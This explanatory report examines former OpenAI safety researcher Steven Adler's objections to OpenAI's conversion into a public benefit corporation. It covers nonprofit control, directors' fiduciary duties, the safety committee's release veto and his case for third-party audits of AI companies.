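# Steven Adler's critiques of OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation

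## Who Steven Adler is and how OpenAI's structure changed

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from December 2020 until late 2024. In 2025 he and other former employees publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI gave up that plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring in October. The business is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit, and the nonprofit still chooses those directors. Adler has since questioned whether OpenAI will keep the safety promises that came with the new structure.

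### Adler's work at OpenAI

OpenAI had about 180 employees when Adler arrived and had recently begun selling access to its language model GPT-3. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a podcast interview released in May 2025, he divided his four years there into four jobs. The first was product safety, which meant deciding which uses of the models OpenAI would allow and how to catch customers who broke the rules. The company had no content policy yet, and Adler recalled that its filter for harmful text was the best it had but "far from good enough". He adjusted the filter's thresholds, then worked on a replacement and on the moderation tool that OpenAI later offered developers.

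He next led the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before the model finished training until OpenAI approved the first early uses. He did not lead the full public launch, which came later. He then moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led the evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which test whether a model can do things that would make it risky to release. His team also tested whether models could do useful AI research themselves. His last job at OpenAI was research on AI agents and "AGI readiness". One project tried to distinguish levels of AGI, because people who argued about when it would arrive often meant different things by the term.

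Adler announced his departure on January 27, 2025, some weeks after he had left. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported his post on X, in which he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems working toward human goals, and that racing made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time. He added that a laboratory that wants to be careful still has to speed up if its rivals cut corners. Although the post had little to do with corporate law, it helps explain why he later cared so much about who could tell OpenAI to slow down.

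Those jobs showed him a good deal about how OpenAI made decisions on safety. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed some use of its models without a safeguard, OpenAI considered that in deciding whether to allow the same use. He could also describe how seriously the company had presented its mission to recruits. His interviewers asked him about the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles, and they discussed its promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

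Adler couldn't see everything that happened at OpenAI. He never sat on the board. Within about a week of his arrival, a group of senior colleagues left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, and he warned that his account of the dispute behind their departure was secondhand. When asked what OpenAI's leaders wanted, he said he was not sure. He was not aware of any rigorous internal analysis of what would happen if AI systems began to improve themselves, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might have reasons to keep such work private. His account is useful evidence of what reached someone in his position, but it can't show that no such analysis existed.

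Adler is not a lawyer. Roots of Progress Institute's *Steven Adler*, a short biography in his own words, lists degrees in computer science and economics. He had also left OpenAI almost a year before it settled the final terms of the restructuring with two state attorneys general. His word therefore carries most weight on how safety work went inside the company, and much less on what directors may legally do, which has to be established from the documents.

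### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It had no owners or shareholders, and its directors had to ensure that its assets served the public, according to *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't about the restructuring. This kind of obligation is called a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for a particular beneficiary or purpose rather than for oneself. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if the directors neglect it. A charity has no shareholders, so in Delaware the attorney general acts on behalf of the beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

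OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had raised $137 million in cash in its early years, along with computing credits, and that by 2019 it estimated building AGI would take roughly $10 billion. Donations were not enough, so it needed investors, but a charity cannot sell shares in itself.

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, which it described as a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

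Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the subsidiary's duty to the Charter came ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. This condition appeared in a large purple box at the start of the agreements. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the business at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

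In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nolan reports that he was back five days later, after pressure from employees and investors. According to *Obsolete*'s *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told Helen Toner, a director, that she had violated her duties by voting for the firing. *Obsolete* objects that her duty was to humanity, not shareholders, which seems right given how OpenAI itself had described the law in 2019. Although the directors owed investors nothing and could remove Altman, people with no formal say in the matter were still able to get him reinstated.

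News that OpenAI meant to restructure was circulating by the autumn of 2024, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9. OpenAI published the plan on December 27. The subsidiary would become a PBC with ordinary shares and would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares, hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's main reasons were that investors wanted conventional shares before investing on the scale it now needed, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

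That second reason is central to the dispute because the 2019 design deliberately put investors' interests second. Directors of a PBC must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of others the company affects, and the public benefit it has named. The law does not require them to put the public benefit first, and only shareholders can sue them if they neglect it. The December plan would therefore have changed both who was in charge and whom they answered to. Adler opposed it in April 2025 in a court brief and an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

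On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its part as "engagement and prompting". Much of the December plan remained, including turning the business into a PBC and removing the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors.

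The announcement left open what "control" would mean in practice. In *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring*, Oreskovic (2025) asked whether the nonprofit would have any real say in day-to-day activities, and whether new investors could dilute its votes along with its shares.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed what it calls the recapitalization, the exchange of capped profit rights for ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A special class of shares, Class N, lets the nonprofit appoint and remove the company's directors, so selling ordinary shares to new investors does not by itself take that power away. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal, subject to a list of conditions, the restructuring agreements. One condition is that a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board can halt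 the release of a model. Another is a mission-only duty, under which the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues.

### The three structures compared

Not For Private Gain, the campaign that organized the April open letter, published the fullest public comparison of the old structure, the December 2024 proposal and the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Adler signed the letter but not the statement, and the statement's judgments are not his.

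| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit's board, down to the level of management | The company's own board; the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's votes | The company's board runs the business; the nonprofit appoints its directors, can remove them, and can halt releases on safety grounds |
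| Whom its directors serve | The mission, ahead of investors | Shareholders, other affected people and a public benefit, in balance | The same balance, except that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of the equity (as reported in 2023), plus all profits above the caps | Shares worth a reported $30 billion, roughly 9% to 19% of the company | 26%, then valued at about $130 billion, plus a warrant for further shares; no right to profits above a cap |

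OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit "continues to control" the company. Not For Private Gain considers the new structure much better than the December proposal but "a significant downgrade" from what existed before. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the meaning of "control" has changed. Until October 2025 it meant authority over the whole business, but it now means choosing the people who run the business, with a veto in one area. The nonprofit does not hold even the power over directors alone, since other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

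The nonprofit's financial stake is harder to judge. Its 26% share, worth $130 billion, implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. When the deal closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The nonprofit also has a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. As OpenAI explains it, the nonprofit benefits if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it receives more shares the further the price is above that mark. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI did not say at the time how many shares the warrant might bring.

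Whether this exchange was fair depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Under the old terms, the nonprofit was entitled to very little of the profit from an ordinary success, but to all of the profit beyond the investors' caps. It now owns about a quarter of the company in either case, with the warrant as partial compensation if the company grows enormously. Anyone who thinks AGI could produce profits far beyond the caps will think the nonprofit gave up a great deal. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports an argument of this kind from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. Someone who expects OpenAI to be just a very successful company could reasonably prefer 26% now. Not For Private Gain declined to give a full verdict because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of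 the old caps nor the full terms of the warrant, and it's hard to see how an outsider could settle the question without them.

The stake has grown since. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025. The nonprofit started that year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in the company's equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. Nearly all its assets are now claims on the company it is supposed to oversee.

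## Adler's argument for keeping the nonprofit in control

Adler argued against the December plan in three places in the spring of 2025. On April 11, he and eleven other former employees asked a federal court for permission to file a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought to stop the restructuring. Later that month he signed Not For Private Gain's (2025) open letter to the two attorneys general, along with law professors, three Nobel laureates and nine other people who had worked at OpenAI. He spoke only for himself in an interview with Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, and deferred to the brief on its contents. They recorded the interview before OpenAI dropped the plan on May 5, but it came out on May 8.

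Adler argues that because OpenAI is building a technology of enormous consequence, whoever governs it should be legally accountable to the public rather than to shareholders, and that the nonprofit's control ensures this. He reasons that OpenAI would not bother to remove this control if it restrained nothing, and he sees no obvious sum of money that would make up for losing it. He also argues that OpenAI had promised to keep the nonprofit in control, and that people relied on this promise when they decided to work there.

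### Control or money

OpenAI usually answered its critics that spring by saying that the nonprofit would survive. "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere," the company told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Adler called this "hiding the ball". He was asking whether the nonprofit would still control the business, and under the December plan it would not have.

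Some other opponents cared more about the money. A coalition of California nonprofits, with about 50 members by April, was also pressing the state's attorney general to act. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, stressed the need for a fair market valuation of the charity's assets, according to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. The disagreement is about the nonprofit's mission. If it exists to do good with its wealth, a large and fair payment is a decent outcome. But grants to schools and clinics, however useful, don't serve a mission of making sure that AGI goes well. Not For Private Gain cited a California ruling that a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them, even if other uses would benefit the public.

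OpenAI reads its mission more broadly, counting free access to ChatGPT and support for education and science as ways of spreading the benefits of AI. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Obsolete that the plan for the nonprofit either abandoned the original purpose or stretched it a long way. The broad reading has some basis, since the mission is about benefits, but it barely addresses the part Adler cared about, how the company builds and releases AGI.

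### Whom the directors would serve

Adler asked Labenz whether humanity would be better off with the group in charge of AGI "legally accountable to humanity and the nonprofit's mission" or required to protect its shareholders. He thought the answer was obvious. Later in the interview, he described the restructuring as making OpenAI accountable "just to its shareholders".

"Just" is too strong. What Adler described is closer to an ordinary company than to a PBC, whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests against others. A board that held back a lucrative model because it was dangerous would not breach this duty merely because shareholders lost money. OpenAI's lawyers cited the duty in a May 15 letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which answered the California coalition and not Adler's group.

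His claim is stronger if "accountable" refers to who can sue the directors, because in a PBC only shareholders can. Not For Private Gain (2025) added, in a second letter on May 12, that there were no reported cases of anyone enforcing a PBC's public benefit since Delaware passed the law more than a decade earlier. So the law would let directors put the mission first, but nobody outside the company could make them do it, and most shareholders would have a financial reason to oppose it.

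A 2019 answer from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supports Adler's argument. When someone asked why the new subsidiary was not a PBC, Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to "custom-write rules" such as a fiduciary duty to the Charter and full control for the nonprofit. The April letter quotes this answer in a note. In another note, the signatories concede that a commercial enterprise could in principle build AGI responsibly. They were arguing only that OpenAI had held itself to a higher standard, had benefited from doing so, and should not abandon it under the kind of pressure the structure was meant to resist, not that every AI company needs a nonprofit in control.

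Adler saw commercial pressure grow while he worked at OpenAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when he joined, new staff learned that OpenAI was a product company as well as a research lab. About halfway through his time there, a speaker opened a safety off-site by telling the room that OpenAI was a research lab as well as a product company. Of the 60 or 70 people present, he counted about four who had joined before the company sold anything. This is one anecdote, but it suggests why he would want the mission's priority written into law, since the people who had absorbed it from the culture were by then a small minority.

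### Whether the control restrained anything

Adler also said that OpenAI was trying to remove the nonprofit's control because the nonprofit had "some moderating influence" on what the company would do. He reasoned that removing this control would not matter if the nonprofit put no constraint on the business and nobody believed that it did.

Another possible explanation is that investors wanted a simpler structure. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the old structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", that many potential investors had declined to invest as a result, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change in the near term. Obsolete cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would have to return $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it failed to convert by the end of 2025.

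This is a limited concession, because the lawyers' sentence is about the kind of equity on offer and does not blame the nonprofit's control. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the *Obsolete* article that made the letter public, instead reports that investors declined because of OpenAI's "unusual governance structure". The article also presents the claim that investors declined as contradicting Bloomberg's report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but a round can attract more money than it needs even if many investors turn it down. The lawyers did admit that investors had set conditions on OpenAI's structure and that its board was weighing the restructuring against that background, which is still awkward for a charity.

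Events after May 5 make the simpler explanation more plausible. OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and SoftBank, which had led the $40 billion round, did not object. Its finance chief said on an earnings call that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really ...". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concluded from SoftBank's press release that it had only ever insisted on shares in a PBC and an end to the profit caps. His analysis is quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*. But SoftBank's calm might equally mean that the control on offer in May was too weak to worry about. Describing the removal of the caps as "simplicity" also understates the change, because uncapped shares are not only easier to understand but also worth more if the company succeeds on a huge scale.

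Other evidence supports Adler. Investors reportedly began asking for changes after the board fired Altman in 2023. OpenAI had complained in December that its board could not directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. Not For Private Gain replied that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so advanced the mission, and was barred only from favoring investors at the mission's expense. That seems right, and it would mean OpenAI was asking to loosen a limit on its board as well as to simplify its shares.

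The inference supports only part of Adler's argument. Somebody evidently thought the mission-first rule might cost money, but that doesn't mean the nonprofit had been using the rule to slow the company down. Todor Markov, another of the twelve, wrote in a declaration filed with the brief that the Charter had provided "no real check on OpenAI's growth and its pursuit of AGI". He and Adler can both be right if the nonprofit had powers it seldom used. The April letter has the same tension. Its signatories accuse OpenAI of rushing safety tests and breaking a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, all under nonprofit control. They answer that when a company breaks an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it.

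### The case for more capital

OpenAI told California's attorney general that training GPT-3 had taken more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier, and that competing had become far more expensive since. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if it could not raise money on similar terms, companies with no charitable mission would overtake it and a few powerful people would end up controlling AGI.

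Mowshowitz, who opposed the December plan, accepted part of this. He thought the old structure had made OpenAI "far less investable", which meant giving more of the company to people who wanted profit and so partly undermining the safeguard.

Adler also acknowledged that OpenAI was under pressure. He told Labenz that its leaders were probably right that they could not coordinate effectively with rival laboratories. He favored rules for all AI companies, such as a minimum testing period before release. He also agreed with his former manager, Miles Brundage, that society needs to be able to verify an AI company's safety practices even if it actively mistrusts the people running the company. Nonprofit control does not provide that verification, and it can't slow down Google. In Adler's account, it is one of several safeguards the world needs, and not obviously the most important.

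The signatories of the April letter had a sharper reply to the argument from competition, which assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI before its rivals do. They thought the main thing that set OpenAI apart was its legal duty to put humanity first, so a plan that dropped the duty to win the race would also drop the best reason for wanting OpenAI to win. They added that building AGI was never the mission, since the Charter counts helping others reach a good outcome as success. This reply is hard to answer when applied to the December plan. It has less force against a plan that keeps some of the duty, because the question is then how much of the duty to trade for how much capital, and neither side offered a way to decide that.

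### Whether any price would be enough

OpenAI also argued that the restructuring would make the nonprofit rich, potentially "the best-resourced charitable organization in history", and so better able to serve its mission. Adler said he was not sure that any "reasonable price" could compensate for the loss of control. A higher valuation might let the nonprofit do more good in education or science, but he thought the nonprofit needed control to fulfill its mission.

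Not For Private Gain went further and argued that no sale price could compensate for the loss of control. The signatories compared OpenAI to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spends the proceeds on other causes. They also cited a Pennsylvania case about the trust that controlled the Hershey chocolate company, in which the court found that even a premium over the market price would be inadequate. They pointed out that the December plan included no payment for control, because the shares OpenAI was offering were in exchange for the nonprofit's existing rights to profit.

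That last point was a serious problem for OpenAI. The general claim that no price would be enough is harder to defend. Control is worth something only if the board is likely to use it well. A board that would never overrule management gives up little by selling it, while a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could pay for a great deal of independent safety research, though OpenAI's December plan did not propose to spend the money that way. The signatories admit that money can buy influence over AGI in principle, but deny that it could buy as much in practice as the nonprofit already had. They may well be right, but that is a judgment about this particular board, not a general principle, so Adler's hedged version is easier to defend than theirs.

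### The promise to employees

Adler told Labenz that he took the Charter "very, very seriously" when he joined. The twelve former employees made the same point to the court. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who filed their brief, wrote that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", as quoted by NBC San Diego. The former employees also called nonprofit control "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". OpenAI's lawyers quoted that phrase in their May 15 letter to show how well the 2019 structure had served the mission, which made it hard for OpenAI to argue that the promise had been a technicality.

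This kind of reliance proves that the promise was valuable to OpenAI. It may not give anyone the right to enforce the promise, since the nonprofit owes its duty to humanity, not to its staff. It is also hard to speak for employees in general. OpenAI reminded the attorney general that virtually all of them backed Altman's return after the nonprofit's board fired him. A former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting him told *Obsolete* that people stood to make millions of dollars from a share sale and feared the company would collapse. Neither account suggests that employees were devoted to the board's authority. OpenAI also pointed out that some of the twelve now worked for Anthropic, a rival that is itself a PBC. Markov was one of those at Anthropic, though he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity.

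Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the twelve former employees permission to file their brief when she ruled on OpenAI's motions to dismiss the case, so the court never weighed whether their arguments were right. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her footnote, in which she wrote that the brief contained "factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. A motion to dismiss tests whether a complaint makes a valid legal claim, so evidence about what recruits believed was of little use at that stage. The post notes that she had accepted a brief from the advocacy group Encode earlier, when she was deciding whether to halt the conversion.

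### How far the May plan met his argument

On its face, OpenAI's announcement of May 5 gave Adler what he had asked for. He had said that the issue was fundamentally whether the nonprofit would retain control over the for-profit, and OpenAI now said that it would. OpenAI wrote in a letter of May 15 that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors, could remove them at any time and for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change to its mission. Labenz, introducing the interview, thought the news looked like "a clear win for Steven and friends".

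The Not For Private Gain letter of May 12 explains why others disagreed. Page Hedley, Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong, Nathan Calvin and Michael Dorff signed it, but Adler did not. OpenAI had published few details, so they considered what Delaware law would provide by default. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business through an entity it wholly owned, and a contract placed the mission ahead of profit. Under the new one, the nonprofit could choose directors as a controlling shareholder, but they would owe the same balancing duty as directors chosen by investors. If they put profit first and the nonprofit fired them, their replacements would have the same duty in the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice. The attorneys general would lose power too, because they supervise the nonprofit's board and can influence the company only to the extent that the board can.

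The directors' duties seem to merit more weight than the headline about control, because Adler wanted control so that the people governing AGI would be answerable to the mission. The May plan kept such people on the nonprofit's board, one level above the business, and put directors with mixed duties in charge of the business itself. The signatories proposed writing a primary duty to the mission into the company's certificate of incorporation, and either giving the nonprofit at least the powers it already had or creating another independent means of enforcement. OpenAI's letter three days later met one of their requests, the power to fire directors. Whitmer told *Obsolete* that he was glad of it but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit had at the time.

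Adler may not have shared this view. Labenz noted that he had not commented since the news, and others who had signed the April letter with him reacted quite differently. Gretchen Krueger, who had also joined the brief, called the decision "an important bar to see upheld" and said she was proud to have pushed for it, but warned that the nonprofit's control still had to be real. Hedley said that it did "not seem at all like a victory", according to Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*. Adler's New York Times essay on OpenAI that October, which Common Dreams reported on, was about the company's commitment to safety.

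By then the attorneys general had taken up part of the problem. Kathy Jennings of Delaware said one of her aims was to ensure that the safety mission had "primacy" over the company's financial interests, according to Delaware News (2025). The mission-only duty in the October agreements meets the May signatories' request, but only when the directors decide safety and security questions.

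## The nonprofit's safety powers after October 2025 and Adler's doubts

The mission-only duty is one of about 20 terms that the attorneys general obtained before they agreed not to oppose the recapitalization. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes them in the most detail. The nonprofit's formal safety powers are much stronger than those OpenAI had offered in December 2024. Whether it can use them well depends on a few part-time directors, most of whom also serve on the board of the company they are supposed to restrain.

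### What the nonprofit can do

The nonprofit can appoint the company's directors as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or a material part of its assets, amend its governance guidelines, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that can vote in director elections, except Class B shares issued in acquisitions. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a weakening of its Class N rights.

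The mission-only duty binds the members of the SSC as well as the company's directors. It is in the certificate of incorporation, the public document that created the company. Tyler Whitmer, a former commercial litigator who signed the campaign's May letter, thinks this gives shareholders a better chance in court if directors put profit ahead of safety. Shareholders would need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them to sue, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with him recorded a week after the deal. The nonprofit, with 26%, is the obvious candidate, since few other shareholders would sue to make the company less profitable.

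The SSC applies this duty to particular models, and it can demand changes or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Otherwise, the company could argue that meeting those thresholds entitled it to release the model. The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

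*The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this veto as more than OpenAI had before and stronger than anything its rival Anthropic is required to have. The first claim is doubtful. Under the California agreement, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and its powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Before the recapitalization, that board could also give the business orders on any subject. The gain is that the committee's powers are now part of an agreement with California, and OpenAI must notify the state's attorney general before materially changing them.

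It is hard to tell how far the approval right extends. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the 2024 resolution was not public, and the agreement requires OpenAI to give the new contract to the attorney general but does not require it to publish the contract. The committee oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, which suggests broad authority, but releases are the only thing the agreement explicitly lets it stop. Outsiders can't be sure that the committee could stop the company from training a dangerous model or using one internally.

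It is also unclear what counts as a safety issue. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, warned that OpenAI might treat pricing, partnerships, release schedules and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the warning in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, though he was "reasonably happy" with the control terms. The agreement partly answers the concern because the duty covers "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role, so anything the committee takes up would seem to qualify. This doesn't help with matters that never reach the committee. Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

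### The people who hold the powers

When the deal closed, the nonprofit's and the company's boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC and serves only on the nonprofit's board. Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information its directors receive. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, another signatory of the May letter, argued that the overlap seriously undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors, because they would mostly be judging themselves. The attorneys general required one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, but allowed a year for it.

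The overlap extends to the SSC. Its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, so three of the four also sat on the company's board. This should make no legal difference on questions that everyone recognizes as safety questions, because both roles require them to consider only the mission. But it could make a practical difference, because as company directors they may have approved budgets and plans that depend on a release before they have to decide, as committee members, whether to stop it. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

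A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. According to Obsolete, four of its eight members plausibly did not. Altman is an employee, and D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that are customers of OpenAI or could gain from its commercial activity. At least one member of the SSC therefore has a business tie that a stricter definition of independence might have ruled out, though such ties do not prove that anyone has voted in their own interest.

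Not For Private Gain also warned that the nonprofit's warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, could bias the SSC toward speed when caution would serve the public better. The mission-only duty should prevent that, but a director could reason that a richer nonprofit can do more for the mission.

Time and staff may be a bigger problem than conflicts of interest. As of November 2025, the SSC consisted of four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Whitmer said that leaving the job to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". The agreement requires the company to provide the research, models and employees that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But those employees would be checking their own employer, which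 is presumably why Whitmer wanted the committee to hire its own staff.

The chief executive is also harder to remove than in 2023, when a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Elon Musk. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, firing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. There were seven such directors at the closing, so five votes were needed. The nonprofit could replace reluctant directors first, but this would be slower and more conspicuous than firing Altman was in 2023.

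### How shareholders could remove a director

Not For Private Gain cites the certificate of incorporation, which lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. It argues that this rule weakens the nonprofit's control because investors could target directors who seem too devoted to the mission. The nonprofit's own shares make such a removal difficult.

Suppose the company has 100 shares with one vote each, and removing a director takes two-thirds of them, or 66.7 votes. If the nonprofit votes its 26 shares against removal, all 66.7 votes have to come from the other 74. The share of those holders who must agree is

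66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 90%.

Microsoft held a stake of about 27% at the closing, so removal would fail if Microsoft voted against it or abstained. If new share issues cut the nonprofit's stake to 15%, the share of the other stockholders' votes needed for removal would fall to about 78%.

The example assumes that votes match ownership and that the rule means two-thirds of all shares. Not For Private Gain describes it only as a two-thirds vote of the shareholders. If the rule instead means two-thirds of the votes cast, the number needed depends on turnout. With the nonprofit's 26 votes against, 52 votes in favor would be enough if no one else voted.

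Even a successful vote would not let investors choose the replacement, because only the nonprofit appoints directors. Investors could also remove only two of the eight directors each year. The threat of removal might still influence a director who wants to stay, but given the ownership stakes in October 2025, it seems a smaller problem than the overlapping boards or the SSC's lack of staff.

### Adler's case for outside verification

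Adler's New York Times essay came out on October 28, 2025, the day the recapitalization closed, but it was about ChatGPT. Altman had announced that OpenAI had reduced serious mental health problems among users and would relax some restrictions, including those on erotica for adults. Adler did not think the public should take this on trust, and he wanted OpenAI to publish its evidence and keep reporting on the problem regularly. He did not assess Class N shares, the mission-only duty or the SSC in the essay, but his reasons for distrusting unsupported safety claims are general enough to raise questions about the new structure.

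One reason is competition, the pressure he had described when he announced his departure. A company may sincerely promise to test its models thoroughly and still shorten the tests when a rival is about to release something. It is most likely to break the promise when the promise is hardest to keep, and it loses little by doing so if nobody outside can check.

The other problem is secrecy. If someone who had led work on dangerous capabilities couldn't tell whether OpenAI had rigorously studied self-improving AI, the public has even less chance of knowing, and reassurance from well-meaning employees is weak evidence.

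He has proposed remedies for both problems. A minimum testing period, required of every AI company, would remove much of the advantage of hurrying, because a company that finished its tests early would still have to wait. A company could run weak tests for the required number of weeks, which is a reason to require audits as well. One of Adler's newsletter posts, listed on Reletter's *Clear-Eyed AI*, is titled "Don't let OpenAI grade its own homework", and he is a listed author of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims. Auditors would also compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The paper notes that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim, so it is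 a better guide to the kind of remedy Adler supports than to his views on the details.

### Whether the argument applies to the committee

The SSC is meant to prevent the failure that Adler describes. Unlike a voluntary promise, its authority is part of an agreement that the attorneys general can enforce in court. The mission-only duty would be a good answer to Adler if investors were the only source of competitive pressure on OpenAI.

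But the mission can also create that pressure. A committee member who accepts OpenAI's argument that falling behind would leave AGI to companies with no charitable mission could conclude, without considering shareholders, that delaying a model would be bad for humanity. The Charter's principles, which the company has to use in carrying out the mission, include technical leadership as well as long-term safety. So a director could obey the duty and still make the same decision as a commercially minded director. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it supports the opposite conclusion, but that promise is not in the certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

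Adler's point about secrecy applies more directly. The committee has generous rights to information, but part-time members without their own staff have to rely largely on what the company's employees choose to show them. Outsiders know even less. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had dealt with a risk. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, citing confidentiality. That confidentiality may be justified, because the discussions could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets, but it prevents the public from knowing whether the committee approves releases because the company has done its work well or would approve them regardless.

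In OpenAI's public reply to its critics, *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". This does not address how outsiders would know whether the nonprofit was using its authority well.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office would keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Todor Markov, one of the former employees who joined Adler's court brief, told Obsolete that the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission gives the attorneys general continuing leverage even though the boards overlap.

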